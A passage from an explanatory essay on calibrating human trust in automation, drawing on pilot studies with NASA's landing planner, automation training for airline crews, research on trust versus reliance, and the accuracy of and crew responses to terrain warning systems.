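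Trust was again highest when pilots were given reasons and lowest when they were given no explanation. Without an explanation, pilots looked up the weather or approach charts behind a recommendation more than 60% of the time. With an estimate, with or without reasons, they did so 28% to 44% of the time. Whether they looked for another airport also depended on the risk.

| Pilots who explored other options | No explanation | Estimate | Estimate and reasons |
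|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk recommendation | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk recommendation | 73% | 76% | 78% |

Pilots could save their effort for the aircraft in most danger only when they had the estimate. Adding the reasons made almost no further difference to their checking, although trust was highest when pilots had them. A designer who looked only at the trust ratings would have thought the reasons had a benefit that was not seen in the pilots' behaviour.

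The extra searching did not follow the planner's reliability either, since by the planner's own calculations it had found the best available option in every case, risky or safe. Sadler and colleagues infer that pilots believed its estimates of risk but doubted that it had found the best alternative when the risk was high. Pilots may instead have searched harder because missing a better alternative would have had worse consequences, which is sensible even with a planner they trust.

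Pilots accepted between 73% and 95% of the recommendations, depending on the condition. The paper's abstract reports that acceptance rose with explanation, but the effect was not statistically significant.

### Calibrating or persuading

The main objection to this view is that an explanation can raise trust whether or not the advice is good. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, cites earlier work in which plausible but incorrect rationales manipulated users' trust. The same objection applies to standardised cockpit displays and car displays.

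An experiment must test both good and bad advice to answer this question. The table uses invented figures to show how often users might follow each kind of advice with two different explanations.

| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% |
| Explanation that persuades | 85% | 65% |
| Explanation that calibrates | 85% | 30% |

The persuasive and calibrating explanations look identical when all the advice is good. If only 80% of it is good, and a correct decision means following good advice or rejecting bad advice, users are right 66% of the time with no explanation, 75% with the persuasive one and 82% with the calibrating one. Persuasion therefore improves the average when a machine is usually right, so it is easily mistaken for calibration. It does harm when the machine is wrong, and in an emergency landing one such case may outweigh many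 small gains.

To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary the quality of the advice as well as the explanation. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes measuring trust, changing how trustworthy the system really is (for example, by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right), and measuring trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it was a response to the system's real quality. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) calls trust warranted only if the machine's trustworthiness causes it, so a match between trust and capability is not enough. Someone who trusts a good planner because its screen looks professional has the right level of trust by luck, and would trust a bad planner with the same screen just as much.

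Many studies do not meet this standard. For *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 people in South Korea about AI systems they used. Those who trusted a system more also judged their trust to be better calibrated, but a user who completely trusted a poor system could give the same answers. Rehman acknowledges that the survey measures only perceived calibration.

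The second NASA experiment also included no bad advice, but the first came close, because in three of its six scenarios pilots had information that the planner lacked, such as that a passenger needed a hospital. Ho and colleagues compared the pilots' rankings of the diversions with the planner's ranking and with a ranking pooled from all the pilots. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

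| Rankings compared | No explanation | Estimate | Estimate and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot and planner, same information | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Pilot and planner, planner missing information | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Pilot and pooled ranking, planner missing information | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

When pilots saw only the estimate, they moved towards the planner if it had all the relevant information but not if some was missing, as they would if the estimate helped them calibrate their trust. When they also saw reasons, they moved towards the planner by similar amounts in both cases, as they would if the reasons merely persuaded them. They also moved away from what pilots as a group preferred, and Ho and colleagues suspected overtrust.

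That suspicion is worth pursuing, but the evidence for it is weak. The effects of explanation on these rankings were not significant, and each cell of the table is based on a handful of scenarios. The planner's reasons about wind and runways were also correct even when it had no information about the sick passenger, so a pilot who gave them more weight might have made a defensible choice to favor a safer landing over a better hospital.

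An explanation's effect probably depends on what it contains. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question, which people could check, increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. The study also cites work in which explanations improved reliance by showing where and why an AI system might fail. The NASA pilots' screens did not provide this kind of information about the planner itself.

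### Showing lay users a model's limitations

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether disclosing an AI model's limitations would calibrate laypeople's trust in it. They recruited 418 people in the UK to judge a model that checked photographs for melanoma, a skin cancer. For each of 15 cases, participants saw the model's melanoma score, a score for the prediction's likely reliability, and a map of the areas of the photograph that most influenced the prediction. Participants then rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy, and those with the best estimates could win a bonus.

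The researchers introduced the model differently to five groups. One group saw no example predictions, while others saw confident examples, unconfident ones or one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a great deal. The researchers also divided participants among five sets of cases, on which the model performed differently. The design therefore varied both the information and the quality of the predictions, as a test of calibration should.

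On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in the individual predictions was about 0.73 in the group that learned of the weakness and 0.67 in the group that saw no examples. Disclosing a serious limitation may have increased trust by making the system seem more honest. But the group that saw both examples without the warning averaged about 0.71, which was not significantly different from either, so the study does not show that the warning itself caused the increase. A general trust questionnaire at the end showed no difference between the groups after the researchers controlled for factors such as people's propensity to trust.

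It is even less clear whether the disclosure improved calibration. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and six benchmarks of the model's performance. The warned group and the group without examples differed significantly on three of the six.

The set of cases that people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in this distance on average, compared with 3% for the introduction. The researchers take this as a sign that participants noticed how good the predictions were. However, part of the effect comes from how the distance is calculated. If everyone gave a rating of 0.70 whatever they saw, the distance would be 0.10 for a set on which the model was 60% accurate and 0.20 for one on which it was 90% accurate. The set of cases accounted for only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which is much weaker evidence that people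 responded to what they saw.

Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either. Participants could see the model's scores and its reasons, but they never learned which lesions were melanomas, so they could not check whether the model was right. Their position was much like that of the people to whom Jones and colleagues gave no feedback.

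## Two other views: train the operator, or manage behaviour instead of trust

A short warning about a model's weakness made little clear difference to the people judging photographs of skin. Airlines gave their pilots much more training, teaching them how cockpit automation behaves and how people behave around it. According to the third view of calibration, this training did more to make automated aircraft safe than better equipment did.

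In 2019, Stephen Casner and Edwin Hutchins argued for training the operator. They wrote that automation prevented many familiar kinds of crash but caused new ones, and that the crash rate fell only after airlines taught pilots about the machine, their own attention and how the job had changed. Both had taken part in the research behind that training.

### What pilots had to learn

Some difficulties appeared as soon as airlines began flying the Boeing 767. *The Introduction of New Cockpit Technology* (Curry, 1985) analysed questionnaires from 102 pilots at three airlines. Most enjoyed flying the aircraft and used its automation because they found it useful. But the way the autopilot interacted with the autothrottle, which sets engine power, often confused them. One pilot described descending with the engines at idle and the autothrottle disconnected but armed. When he selected a speed mode,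 the throttles came out of idle. He thought this was illogical, so he disconnected the autothrottle.

Researchers call it an automation surprise when automation does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. Curry recommended training many pilots to "turn it off" instead of trying to "program" their way out. Reprogramming is risky because the aircraft keeps flying while the pilot types. Turn-it-off training teaches pilots to disconnect automation they cannot explain, then fly by hand. According to Casner and Hutchins, airlines gave this training to pilots who tended to trust automation over their own judgement. Pilots need only notice that the autopilot has confused them to follow the rule, even if they do not know how reliable it is.

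Airlines first tried longer manuals. The Boeing 727 manual had 342 pages in 1970, the 757 manual had about 1,500 in 1983, and the current Airbus A320 manual has roughly 2,700. Nobody could memorise that much, so researchers and pilots worked out what crews most needed to know.

They looked for simple mental models of the machine itself, meaning an understanding of what it does, how it works and where it fails. A good mental model helps a pilot understand behaviour that no instructor has demonstrated.

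Pilots also had to learn about themselves. Casner and Hutchins describe a crew in 1988 who chatted before take-off and forgot to set the wing flaps. The system meant to warn of this mistake was not working, and the aircraft stalled just after take-off, killing 14 people. Casner and Hutchins use the crash to illustrate how pilots came to treat warnings as their main check on a flight instead of a backup. Training therefore covered how attention drifts when a machine does the work, how false alarms make people ignore later ones, and how surprise slows a person who has to take over.

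One of the two pilots handles the controls. Airlines used to call the other the "pilot not flying", but they renamed the role "pilot monitoring", gave it more active duties and taught techniques for carrying them out. Crews learned to treat the automation as a team member that could be wrong like any other, while they remained responsible for the flight.

### Did training bring the crash rate down?

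Casner and Hutchins base their argument on the order of events in the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation.

| Date | Event | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Airlines adopt jet engines and radar | Falls steeply, then levels off |
| 1974 | FAA requires terrain warnings | No immediate drop |
| 1983 | Advanced autopilots enter service | Flat |
| 1993 | FAA requires collision warnings | No immediate drop |
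| 1996 | Advanced autopilots are in about half the fleet | Still flat |
| Late 1990s and early 2000s | Airlines build research on automation into training | Falls |

They add that cockpits changed little during the final period, regulations did not change and airlines were recruiting similar pilots, which leaves training as the explanation.

The claim about equipment is wrong in at least one respect. In the second half of the 1990s, airlines began fitting the enhanced ground proximity warning system (EGPWS), which adds position data and a terrain database to the older warning. In 2000 the FAA issued a rule requiring this class of equipment. Fewer crashes into terrain would have lowered the total regardless of what pilots had learned. Advanced autopilots also kept spreading after 1996, so any benefit from them would have kept growing while training improved.

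A flat total does not show that the earlier warnings failed, either. Suppose an industry has 20 crashes a year, eight of them into terrain. New warnings prevent five of the eight, but misunderstandings of new autopilots cause five others, so the total stays at 20. Training then prevents those five, and the total falls to 15. Anyone who looked only at the total would credit training with the whole improvement, although the warnings prevented just as many crashes. This example fits Casner and Hutchins's own account, in which automation removed old causes of crashes and added new ones. Training is still important in that account, as the remedy for problems that automation created.

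The date of the training is also uncertain. According to an article published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), about ten years earlier a committee of the US airlines' trade association was still calling for carriers to act soon on pilot training. If so, the change probably came too late to explain much of a fall in the late 1990s, though it could have contributed to a later one. Research on what to teach was still under way. Wiener (1999), in *Transition to Glass*, surveyed pilots at one airline on their first day of training for an advanced aircraft, again after three or four months, and again about a year after they began flying it.

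The problem persisted. Rosenkrans (2012) quotes Dave McKenney, an airline captain who directed training programmes at a pilots' union, as saying that crews "are not all adequately trained" for automated systems, especially in demanding situations. Crashes were already rare by then, so either incomplete training was enough to achieve much of the improvement, or other changes contributed more than Casner and Hutchins allow.

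A better test would compare airlines that flew similar aircraft but changed their training in different years. If training was responsible, crashes and serious incidents involving confusion about automation should have fallen first at the airlines that changed first. Crashes alone are too rare to compare, so the test would need incident reports or observations of crews.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 are more direct evidence that pilots need to know about their automation. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) explains that Boeing added software to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s, and insisted that pilots of those models needed no training to switch. Before the first crash, pilots did not know the software existed, so they could not prepare for what it might do. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Autopilot Training Can Teach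 Carmakers and Drivers* cites the crashes alongside Casner and Hutchins's argument as a reminder of the risk. But training could not have covered software that Boeing had not disclosed, so the crashes show a failure of design and disclosure as much as of training.

Early training still varies. Bender and Hayden (2025), in *Investigating Young Pilots’ Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation*, interviewed four flight instructors and seven trainees. The instructors spent five to ten hours on automation during the instrument flying course and did not agree on how much was right. Trainees complained of inconsistent lessons and felt overwhelmed when programming the automation while flying and talking to controllers. Six of the seven said they would disconnect it if they ran into difficulty, so they seem to have learned the rule to turn it off. The sample was small, came mostly from one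 university and did not include airline training.

### Pilots who distrust on purpose

Experienced pilots may learn as much from each other and from daily flying as from their employers. Bhana (2010), in *Trust but Verify*, describes a survey of 273 pilots at a major airline, all experienced in highly automated aircraft. Many had developed their own ways of staying alert, independently of airline training. Some called out every change in the automation's mode (the state that determines which functions it performs and how). Others used simpler modes that gave them more to do, and 85.3% flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed.

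Several pilots deliberately distrusted the automation. One treated it "like a bad copilot" during mode changes. Another assumed that it would fail every time it had to level off at a chosen altitude. If it levels off correctly on almost every flight, his stated trust is far too low, but that distrust probably makes him monitor it better. He may privately expect it to succeed and act as though it will fail. Either way, he can monitor well without an accurate level of trust.

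These are the pilots' own descriptions, and their colleagues may behave differently. A pilot with 36 years' experience in jets, who also checked other pilots' flying, said most of the pilots he flew with did not back up the automation with basic instrument readings.

### Trust and reliance as separate targets

The fourth view of calibration is that if pilots can monitor well while their trust is wrong, designers and managers might do better to try to improve monitoring directly. Its supporters point out that trust is only one influence on what people do. In Lee and See's own account, reliance also depends on workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of using the automation.

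Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance, which they call dependence. The average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily rely on it more. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, separates aids that are always present from automation that a person can switch on and off. Even with aids that are always present, trust influences reliance, as do the aid's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and previous experience.

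Trust can have an effect even when the correlation across people is low. The table gives invented figures for three operators before and after a fault.

| Operator | Trust before | Trust after | Use before | Use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 60% | 40% |
| B | 7 | 5 | 80% | 60% |
| C | 5 | 3 | 60% | 40% |

Across the three operators, the correlation between trust and use is zero, both before and after the fault. B may use the automation most because B has the most work to do. But every operator who loses two points of trust uses the automation 20 percentage points less. Trust ratings therefore wouldn't help a manager predict which operator would rely most on the automation, though they might help a good deal in predicting how a fault would affect each operator.

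Results on monitoring conflict too. Muir and Moray's operators watched the pump less when they trusted it, and the drivers in Hergeth's work likewise looked up less often. But among airline pilots using NASA's landing planner, adding reasons to an estimate raised trust with almost no change in how much they checked. In a 1993 experiment by Singh and colleagues, the people who seemed most disposed to complacency caught more failures when reliability was constant. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation* describes findings on this question as scarce. Earlier observations by the same researchers had suggested that people look less at automation they trust, but nobody had formally analysed those data.

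Designers can also change reliance without changing trust. Ranes and colleagues found that army aviators accepted prompts to use automation more readily when they were busy, but relied on it for longer when they had chosen to switch it on themselves. They therefore recommend prompts that respond to workload, in systems that leave the choice to the operator. Using the automation improved these pilots' scores, but the same prompts would lead to misuse if the automation performed worse than the pilot, and a busy pilot would have little time to notice.

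### The dispute over folk models

Some critics object to the concept of trust itself. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue that human factors relies on everyday psychological ideas that look like scientific explanations. A folk model, in their sense, replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that researchers can measure. No observation could prove it false, and people easily extend it to situations it was never meant to cover.

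Their main example was complacency, not trust. When the Royal Majesty ran aground, its officers had not compared the GPS with Loran-C. Calling them complacent adds nothing to that description if the only evidence of complacency is that they did not make the comparison.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had already pointed out in 2000 that an operator who misses a fault has not necessarily monitored badly. Suppose an operator with several displays looks at one of them every 20 seconds, which is sensible because that system rarely fails. If a fault signal lasts five seconds, the operator will miss it three times out of four. Before calling the operator complacent, a researcher has to establish how often a good operator would have looked.

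Dekker and Hollnagel propose focusing less on uncertain states of mind and more on how people perform. An investigator would record which instruments the officers compared, how often, and what they did when the readings disagreed. An airline could then change those practices without deciding how much anyone trusted the equipment.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008. Citing a large body of experiments, they argued that researchers can define and measure trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). Wickens's later review with Patton is compatible with that argument, because trust can be real and measurable even if it poorly predicts who will rely on a machine.

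Later evidence has also contradicted some claims from research on trust, such as the order in which Muir expected trust to develop, so those claims were falsifiable. The charge of unfalsifiability is fairer against Lee and See's view that the order depends on the information available, because that view could fit almost any result.

A designer who looks only at performance can also miss the reasons for it. Two pilots may both leave an autopilot on while it turns the wrong way, one because she is sure it is right and the other because he is busy with a failed engine. She needs better information about the autopilot, while he needs less to do. The concept of trust is useful in such a case if there is separate evidence of trust, such as what the pilots said before the event or how they behaved when they had time to spare.

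### Rules and their limits

Managing behaviour directly usually means setting rules for when to use automation and how to check it. The instructors whom Bender and Hayden interviewed told students to use automation only in straight and level flight, and not to rely on it in bad weather. They also taught students to give flying, navigating and communicating priority over automating. A student can follow these instructions without an accurate idea of how often the autopilot fails.

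Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener proposed in 1994 that airlines derive their rules for using automation from a stated philosophy. The philosophy explains why pilots use automation, policies apply that reasoning to particular situations, and procedures set out the steps. Deciding the rules in advance means the crew doesn't have to judge the automation during an emergency.

Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish work as people imagine it from work as people do it, and argue that a gap between the two is unavoidable. Procedures describe imagined work, so they cannot cover every situation. In unusual situations, breaking a procedure can be safer than following it, because its writers did not foresee what the crew would face. Hollnagel and Dekker again cite the 737 MAX, since nobody had written a procedure for software that pilots did not know about.

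They cite a study of operating theatres by Richard Cook and David Woods, in which new patient-monitoring equipment came with a display that did not suit the work. Before each operation, technicians had to connect, label and reset the sensors, and arrange the screen so that the anaesthetic team could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Staff came to call this the "normal" screen, although they had to recreate it every time. Using the display strictly as designed would have made the patients less safe.

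This is in some tension with the proposal to focus on performance. Dekker and Hollnagel want researchers to study what people do, but not so that managers can force everyone to do the same thing. They think systems need variation in how people work. Rules are therefore most useful for foreseen failures, such as a navigation receiver losing its signal. For other failures, operators still have to judge whether the automation is helping.

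### Responsive machines and open-ended decisions

John Lee, who wrote the 2004 review with Katrina See, argued in a 2023 paper with Erin Chiou that research on calibration neglects the relationship between people and increasingly capable automation. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) summarises their position: the goal is to support a process of trusting through the automation's "responsivity", rather than to maximise or calibrate trust. To analyse this process, Chiou and John Lee examine the situation in which people and machines make decisions, the signals they exchange, the sequence of their interactions and the strategies they adopt. They judge success by cooperation and resilience in the whole system, and think the ability to resolve conflicting goals may matter more than reliability.

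NASA's landing planner illustrates the difference, although it was not their example. When only the pilot knew that a passenger needed a hospital, well-calibrated trust would have meant giving the planner's ranking less weight. A responsive planner would let the pilot report the problem, or prompt the pilot for such information, and then rank the airports again. The pilot would get better advice as well as a better estimate of how good it was.

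Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee have tried to make the idea measurable. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, they define responsivity as a machine's ability to anticipate needs and respond helpfully as circumstances change, given the goals of the work. Their team listed 15 issues that might affect an operator's trust and grouped them under five criteria.

| Criterion | What the machine should do |
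|---|---|
| Ability | Have the resources for its task, and say in good time when it lacks them |
| Human-centred | Anticipate the person's needs and notice when the person misses a signal |
| Collaboration | Make clear who does what, and take the initiative where appropriate |
| Contextualisation | Monitor and interpret changes in its surroundings and in itself |
| Prioritisation | Put shared goals first, even when they conflict with the person's own |

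The team searched for studies that supported or contradicted these criteria, found 2,981 titles and prioritised 315. They report substantial support for the criteria but have not yet turned them into a tested scale, and they acknowledge that critics have asked for a more measurable concept. There is not yet evidence that people work better with machines that score well on the criteria.

Parts of the proposal still depend on calibration. A machine that announces its limits gives the operator a reason to trust it less at that moment, which Lee and See would have recommended in 2004. The last criterion makes calibration harder, because when a machine acts against its operator's immediate wishes, the operator has to judge whether it has understood the shared goal. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* is sympathetic to Chiou and John Lee's view, but adds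 that responsive systems would have to take account of human values, social norms and conflicts between them.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, accept calibration as an aim in what decision theorists call small worlds, where the options and possible outcomes are known, even if their probabilities are not. They reject it for large worlds, where people may not know all the options or outcomes, or even what they want. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's answer was justified, but the length of the path was the wrong thing to ask about.

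They argue that calibration requires a known correct answer, a stable standard for judging the machine, and a fixed set of goals and alternatives. They also argue that it reduces the decision to accepting or rejecting the machine's advice. They propose that people and AI systems work at three levels: choosing between options, selecting a strategy for choosing, and deciding which goals and alternatives matter. Relying on a machine is only one strategy, and the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

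Benk and Sokol do not say that trust is irrelevant. They also acknowledge a difficulty with their own approach: if people should judge a decision by how well someone made it, the hiker's choice could count as a success despite her injury, which many would find absurd. They consider the reply that calibration only needs a more exact definition. Ziyang Guo and colleagues offer one based on statistical decision theory, but Benk and Sokol object that it assumes known values and an ideal choice for comparison, so it works only once the problem is settled.

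Many cockpit warnings concern questions that are settled in this sense. Whether an aircraft is on course to hit a mountain has a definite answer, which investigators can usually establish. Choosing an airport for a sick passenger is more open, because two competent pilots may disagree about how much extra landing risk is worth taking to reach a hospital sooner.

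## Did better sensors make pilots trust their warnings?

Engineers can check how often terrain warnings are correct and improve the sensors so that more of them are. To find out whether this also increased pilots' trust, researchers need to distinguish four measures. Alert accuracy is the share of alerts that are for a real danger. Stated trust is what pilots say about the system. Compliance is how often they follow an alert, and the accident rate is how often aircraft crash. Any of these can improve while another stays the same, and there is less evidence on stated trust than on the other three.

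### The arithmetic of a rare danger

Let p be the share of flights that really are heading for terrain (the hazard rate). Let h be the share of those flights on which the system sounds an alert (the hit rate), and f the share of safe flights on which it sounds one anyway (the false-alert rate, which here includes nuisance alerts). The chance that an alert is real is then:

P(hazard given alert) = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

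The table applies this to 10 million flights, with invented rates and a hit rate of 0.99.

| Hazard rate | False-alert rate | Real alerts | Unneeded alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 9% |

Even if a system catches 99% of dangerous flights and stays silent on 99.9% of safe ones, only 1% of its alerts are real. Raising the hit rate to 100% would add just one real alert to every 99, while cutting the false-alert rate a hundredfold would make half the alerts real. In the last row, better training makes dangerous descents ten times rarer while the equipment stays the same, and alert accuracy falls from 50% to 9%. Pilots at the safest airlines may therefore hear the least accurate warnings.

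False alarms can make people respond more slowly to later alarms, or not at all, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. But low accuracy is a poor reason to ignore a cockpit warning. A crew that thinks an alert has a 1% chance of being real should still climb if a crash would be more than 99 times as bad as a needless climb, which it obviously would be. Pilots can therefore comply with a warning every time, even if they expect it to be wrong.

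### From a downward beam to a map

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early in cloud and hit a mountain about 25 miles west of Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Safety specialists call this kind of accident controlled flight into terrain, because the crew unintentionally fly a working aircraft into the ground. According to *Breaking the Chain*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the crash led the FAA to require the ground proximity warning system (GPWS) on large airliners.

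GPWS relied on a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground below. A computer looked for dangerous patterns, such as ground rising too quickly towards the aircraft, but the system could not detect terrain ahead. An aircraft flying level at 250 knots, 1,000 feet above a plain, would hit a 5-degree slope about 27 seconds after passing over its foot, and a 45-degree slope in less than two and a half seconds. The altimeter would show nothing unusual until the slope began. AOPA gives a similar range for real warnings, from a few seconds to perhaps 30.

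GPWS also had no data on where the runways were. A normal landing looks much like a descent into a field, so the designers had to disengage part of the detection logic for landing, as AIN (2006) reported from a safety seminar. That reduced needless warnings but removed protection from crews who had lowered the wheels and flaps and were descending short of the runway.

According to AOPA, early GPWS still gave so many false warnings that crews tended to ignore them or lose time deciding whether they were real. IATA, the airlines' trade association, takes the same view in *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019). Both accounts were written decades later and include no trust ratings from the time, but they are consistent with the idea that inaccurate alerts cause distrust.

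Its successor in the 1990s, EGPWS, uses the aircraft's position, ideally from GPS, to compare the projected flight path with a stored map of terrain, obstacles and runways. It continually calculates two zones ahead of the aircraft and gives a caution or a warning if mapped terrain enters one of them. Because the map includes runways, EGPWS can also warn a crew who are too low for their distance from the nearest one, even with the wheels and flaps set for landing. It still has the older downward-looking functions.

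AOPA suggests that pilots find these warnings easier to believe because many aircraft show the terrain on a map display. That can be only part of the explanation, because neither pilot had selected the terrain display before 65% of the terrain alerts in recordings that IATA published from the manufacturer, Honeywell.

### How many warnings were real

The best-known count of false and nuisance alerts comes from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Avoidance of Controlled Flight into Terrain (CFIT)* (2007). The regulator examined flight recordings from April 2005 to March 2006 that covered 37% of UK operators' flights. It found 54 "hard" warnings, which tell the crew to pull up, and judged 12 of them genuine. It also stated that false and nuisance warnings were about seven times as frequent as genuine ones.

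These figures do not seem to match, because 42 unneeded warnings are only 3.5 times as many as 12. The higher figure probably includes another 41 "pull up" warnings, which the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *CAA Paper 2011/03* (2011) says appeared in mandatory incident reports for the same year. Together, the recordings and reports list 95 warnings, and subtracting the 12 genuine ones leaves 83, which is 6.9 times 12. If the CAA did calculate it this way, the higher figure is weak, because it treats all 41 reported warnings as unneeded and may count some events twice. The recordings alone suggest that 22% of hard warnings were genuine.

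Don Bateman, the Honeywell engineer behind GPWS and EGPWS, acknowledged the problem but argued that operators could fix most of it. He told FlightGlobal that database errors typically caused about two-thirds of unwanted warnings, and that Honeywell supplied updates for free. In *Indispensable Upgrades*, Bateman (2008) added that many airlines had never updated the database since receiving the equipment. More than half of the 18,000 large jets with EGPWS also lacked a direct GPS feed, so their units relied on less reliable estimates of position and height.

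Bateman had an interest in defending his product, but Honeywell's recordings from more than 18 million flights between 1997 and mid-2012 broadly support him. The table groups the causes of the look-ahead and runway-related alerts.

| Cause of alert | Share |
|---|---|
| Runway missing from the database | 44% |
| Other database errors or lack of detail | 15% |
| Wrong position or altitude | 26% |
| Manoeuvring near terrain in visual flight | 12% |
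| Premature descent, or flight towards terrain or an obstacle | 2% |
| Other | 1% |

Database problems account for 59%, close to his two-thirds. Just 2% of alerts came from a real descent or flight towards terrain, far below the CAA's 22%, but Honeywell's figures include cautions as well as hard warnings and cover many versions of the equipment. Even if every operator had added the missing runways, that share would have risen only to about 4%.

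It is harder to tell how much the recommended equipment improves accuracy. Bateman put unwanted alerts from properly equipped aircraft at less than one per 20,000 flights, or 50 per million. That is only slightly below the 60 warnings per million that Honeywell's 2005 analysis suggested for large jets in general, though the two figures may count different kinds of alert. If 1 flight in 100,000 met a real hazard, as in the first example, one unwanted alert per 20,000 flights would still mean about five unwanted alerts for each real one.

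Old software and poor position data also cause missed warnings. In 2006 an airliner hit power lines about 1,200 metres short of a runway in Mexico without any alert. Bateman calculated that current software and a GPS feed would have given the crew more than 30 seconds' notice. The UK Civil Aviation Authority describes two UK aircraft that came close to terrain after inadequate warnings, one within 56 feet at Addis Ababa and the other within 121 feet at Khartoum. Neither aircraft's terrain system used GPS as its position source. Systems with the same name can therefore deserve different levels of trust, and a pilot who moves between aircraft may not know which has the better version.

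### What crews did when warned

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) feared that frequent unneeded warnings would slow crews down, but its own data did not show this. In all 12 genuine cases, the crew reacted well within the expected time. The CAA later concluded that a claim from international research, that crews do not always react immediately, "did not apply" to UK operators. Twelve cases are too few to support that conclusion. Even if 22% of crews reacted slowly, there would be about a 5% chance of 12 prompt reactions in a row.

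The study does show that compliance can be high even when most warnings are unneeded. One reason may be that hard warnings are too rare for most pilots to learn from. A pilot who makes 500 flights a year for 30 years makes 15,000 in total. That pilot would receive an average of 0.4 hard warnings at the CAA's estimate of 26 per million flights, or 0.9 at Honeywell's figure of 60 per million. Most pilots must therefore base their trust in the "pull up" warning on training, colleagues' stories and lesser alerts rather than on their own experience of it.

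Some pilots get the same unneeded alert repeatedly because they fly in places that tend to trigger it. After a crash in 2005 killed 15 people on the approach to Lockhart River in Queensland, Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, warned that nuisance alerts on the approach could condition crews to ignore the equipment in order to complete the landing. If repeated unneeded alerts do make pilots trust warnings less, the effect is more likely to appear on routes like this than in a national average.

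Honeywell's recordings provide a much larger sample of pilots' responses. *À la Mode* (Darby, 2012) reports an analysis by the company's Yasuo Ishihara, who counted a response when the nose rose by more than 1.4 degrees after an alert. The most common response time was two seconds. Ishihara had expected pilots to respond faster and more often to "pull up" than to milder alerts, but he found little difference for most alerts.

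Pilots responded unusually often to alerts that the wheels were still up near the ground, second only to wind shear alerts. The gear alerts belong to a class in which 57% of alerts were false, so accuracy alone does not explain the high response rate. Crews can easily check a gear alert by glancing at the lever and lights, but in cloud they cannot check a terrain alert by looking for the mountain.

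The two-second figure covers only pilots who responded, and the recording stopped ten seconds after each alert. The data also lack the date, time and weather. On a clear day, procedures often allow a crew who can see the terrain to carry on, so some pilots who did not respond may have acted correctly.

More recent evidence from business aviation is less reassuring. NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, reported that its working group had found response rates to warnings "generally quite poor", apparently regardless of daylight, weather or terrain. The group's leader said there were signs that crews overestimate the time they have, or do not regard the warnings as legitimate. Only the second explanation concerns trust, since a crew who fully believe a warning may still respond late if they think they have 20 seconds to deal with it. Response data alone cannot show what pilots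 were thinking, so NBAA has begun a survey to find out.

### Why terrain accidents fell

AOPA compares accident rates for large Western-built jets in two periods.

| Region | 1965–1974 | 1995–2002 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America and Western Europe | 1 per 830,000 flights | 1 per 91 million flights | About 110-fold |
| Rest of the world | 1 per million flights | 1 per 1.6 million flights | 1.6-fold |

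The regions that adopted EGPWS most widely improved far more, which is good evidence that the equipment helped. But those regions also had better air traffic control and more money for training. A rate of one in 91 million must be based on very few accidents, so the 110-fold figure is imprecise. The comparison also leaves out the 20 years when airlines used the original GPWS. A former test pilot said at the seminar AIN covered that terrain accidents had declined significantly since 1974. If so, a system that many crews distrusted had already prevented some crashes, contrary to Casner and Hutchins's chronology.

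Accidents can also fall without any change in trust. Let c be the chance that a crew respond correctly to a timely warning, and let h now count only warnings that arrive in time. If every dangerous flight without such a warning and response ends in a crash, then:

Accidents per flight = p × (1 − hc)

Suppose the old equipment warned in time on 50% of dangerous flights, the new equipment does so on 95%, and crews respond correctly to 80% of timely warnings from either. The share of dangerous flights that crash falls from 60% to 24%, even though pilots are no more willing to respond. Perfect responses to the old equipment would have reduced it only to 50%. Timelier warnings could therefore explain much of the real improvement, and we cannot tell from the accident record whether crews also became more likely to respond correctly.

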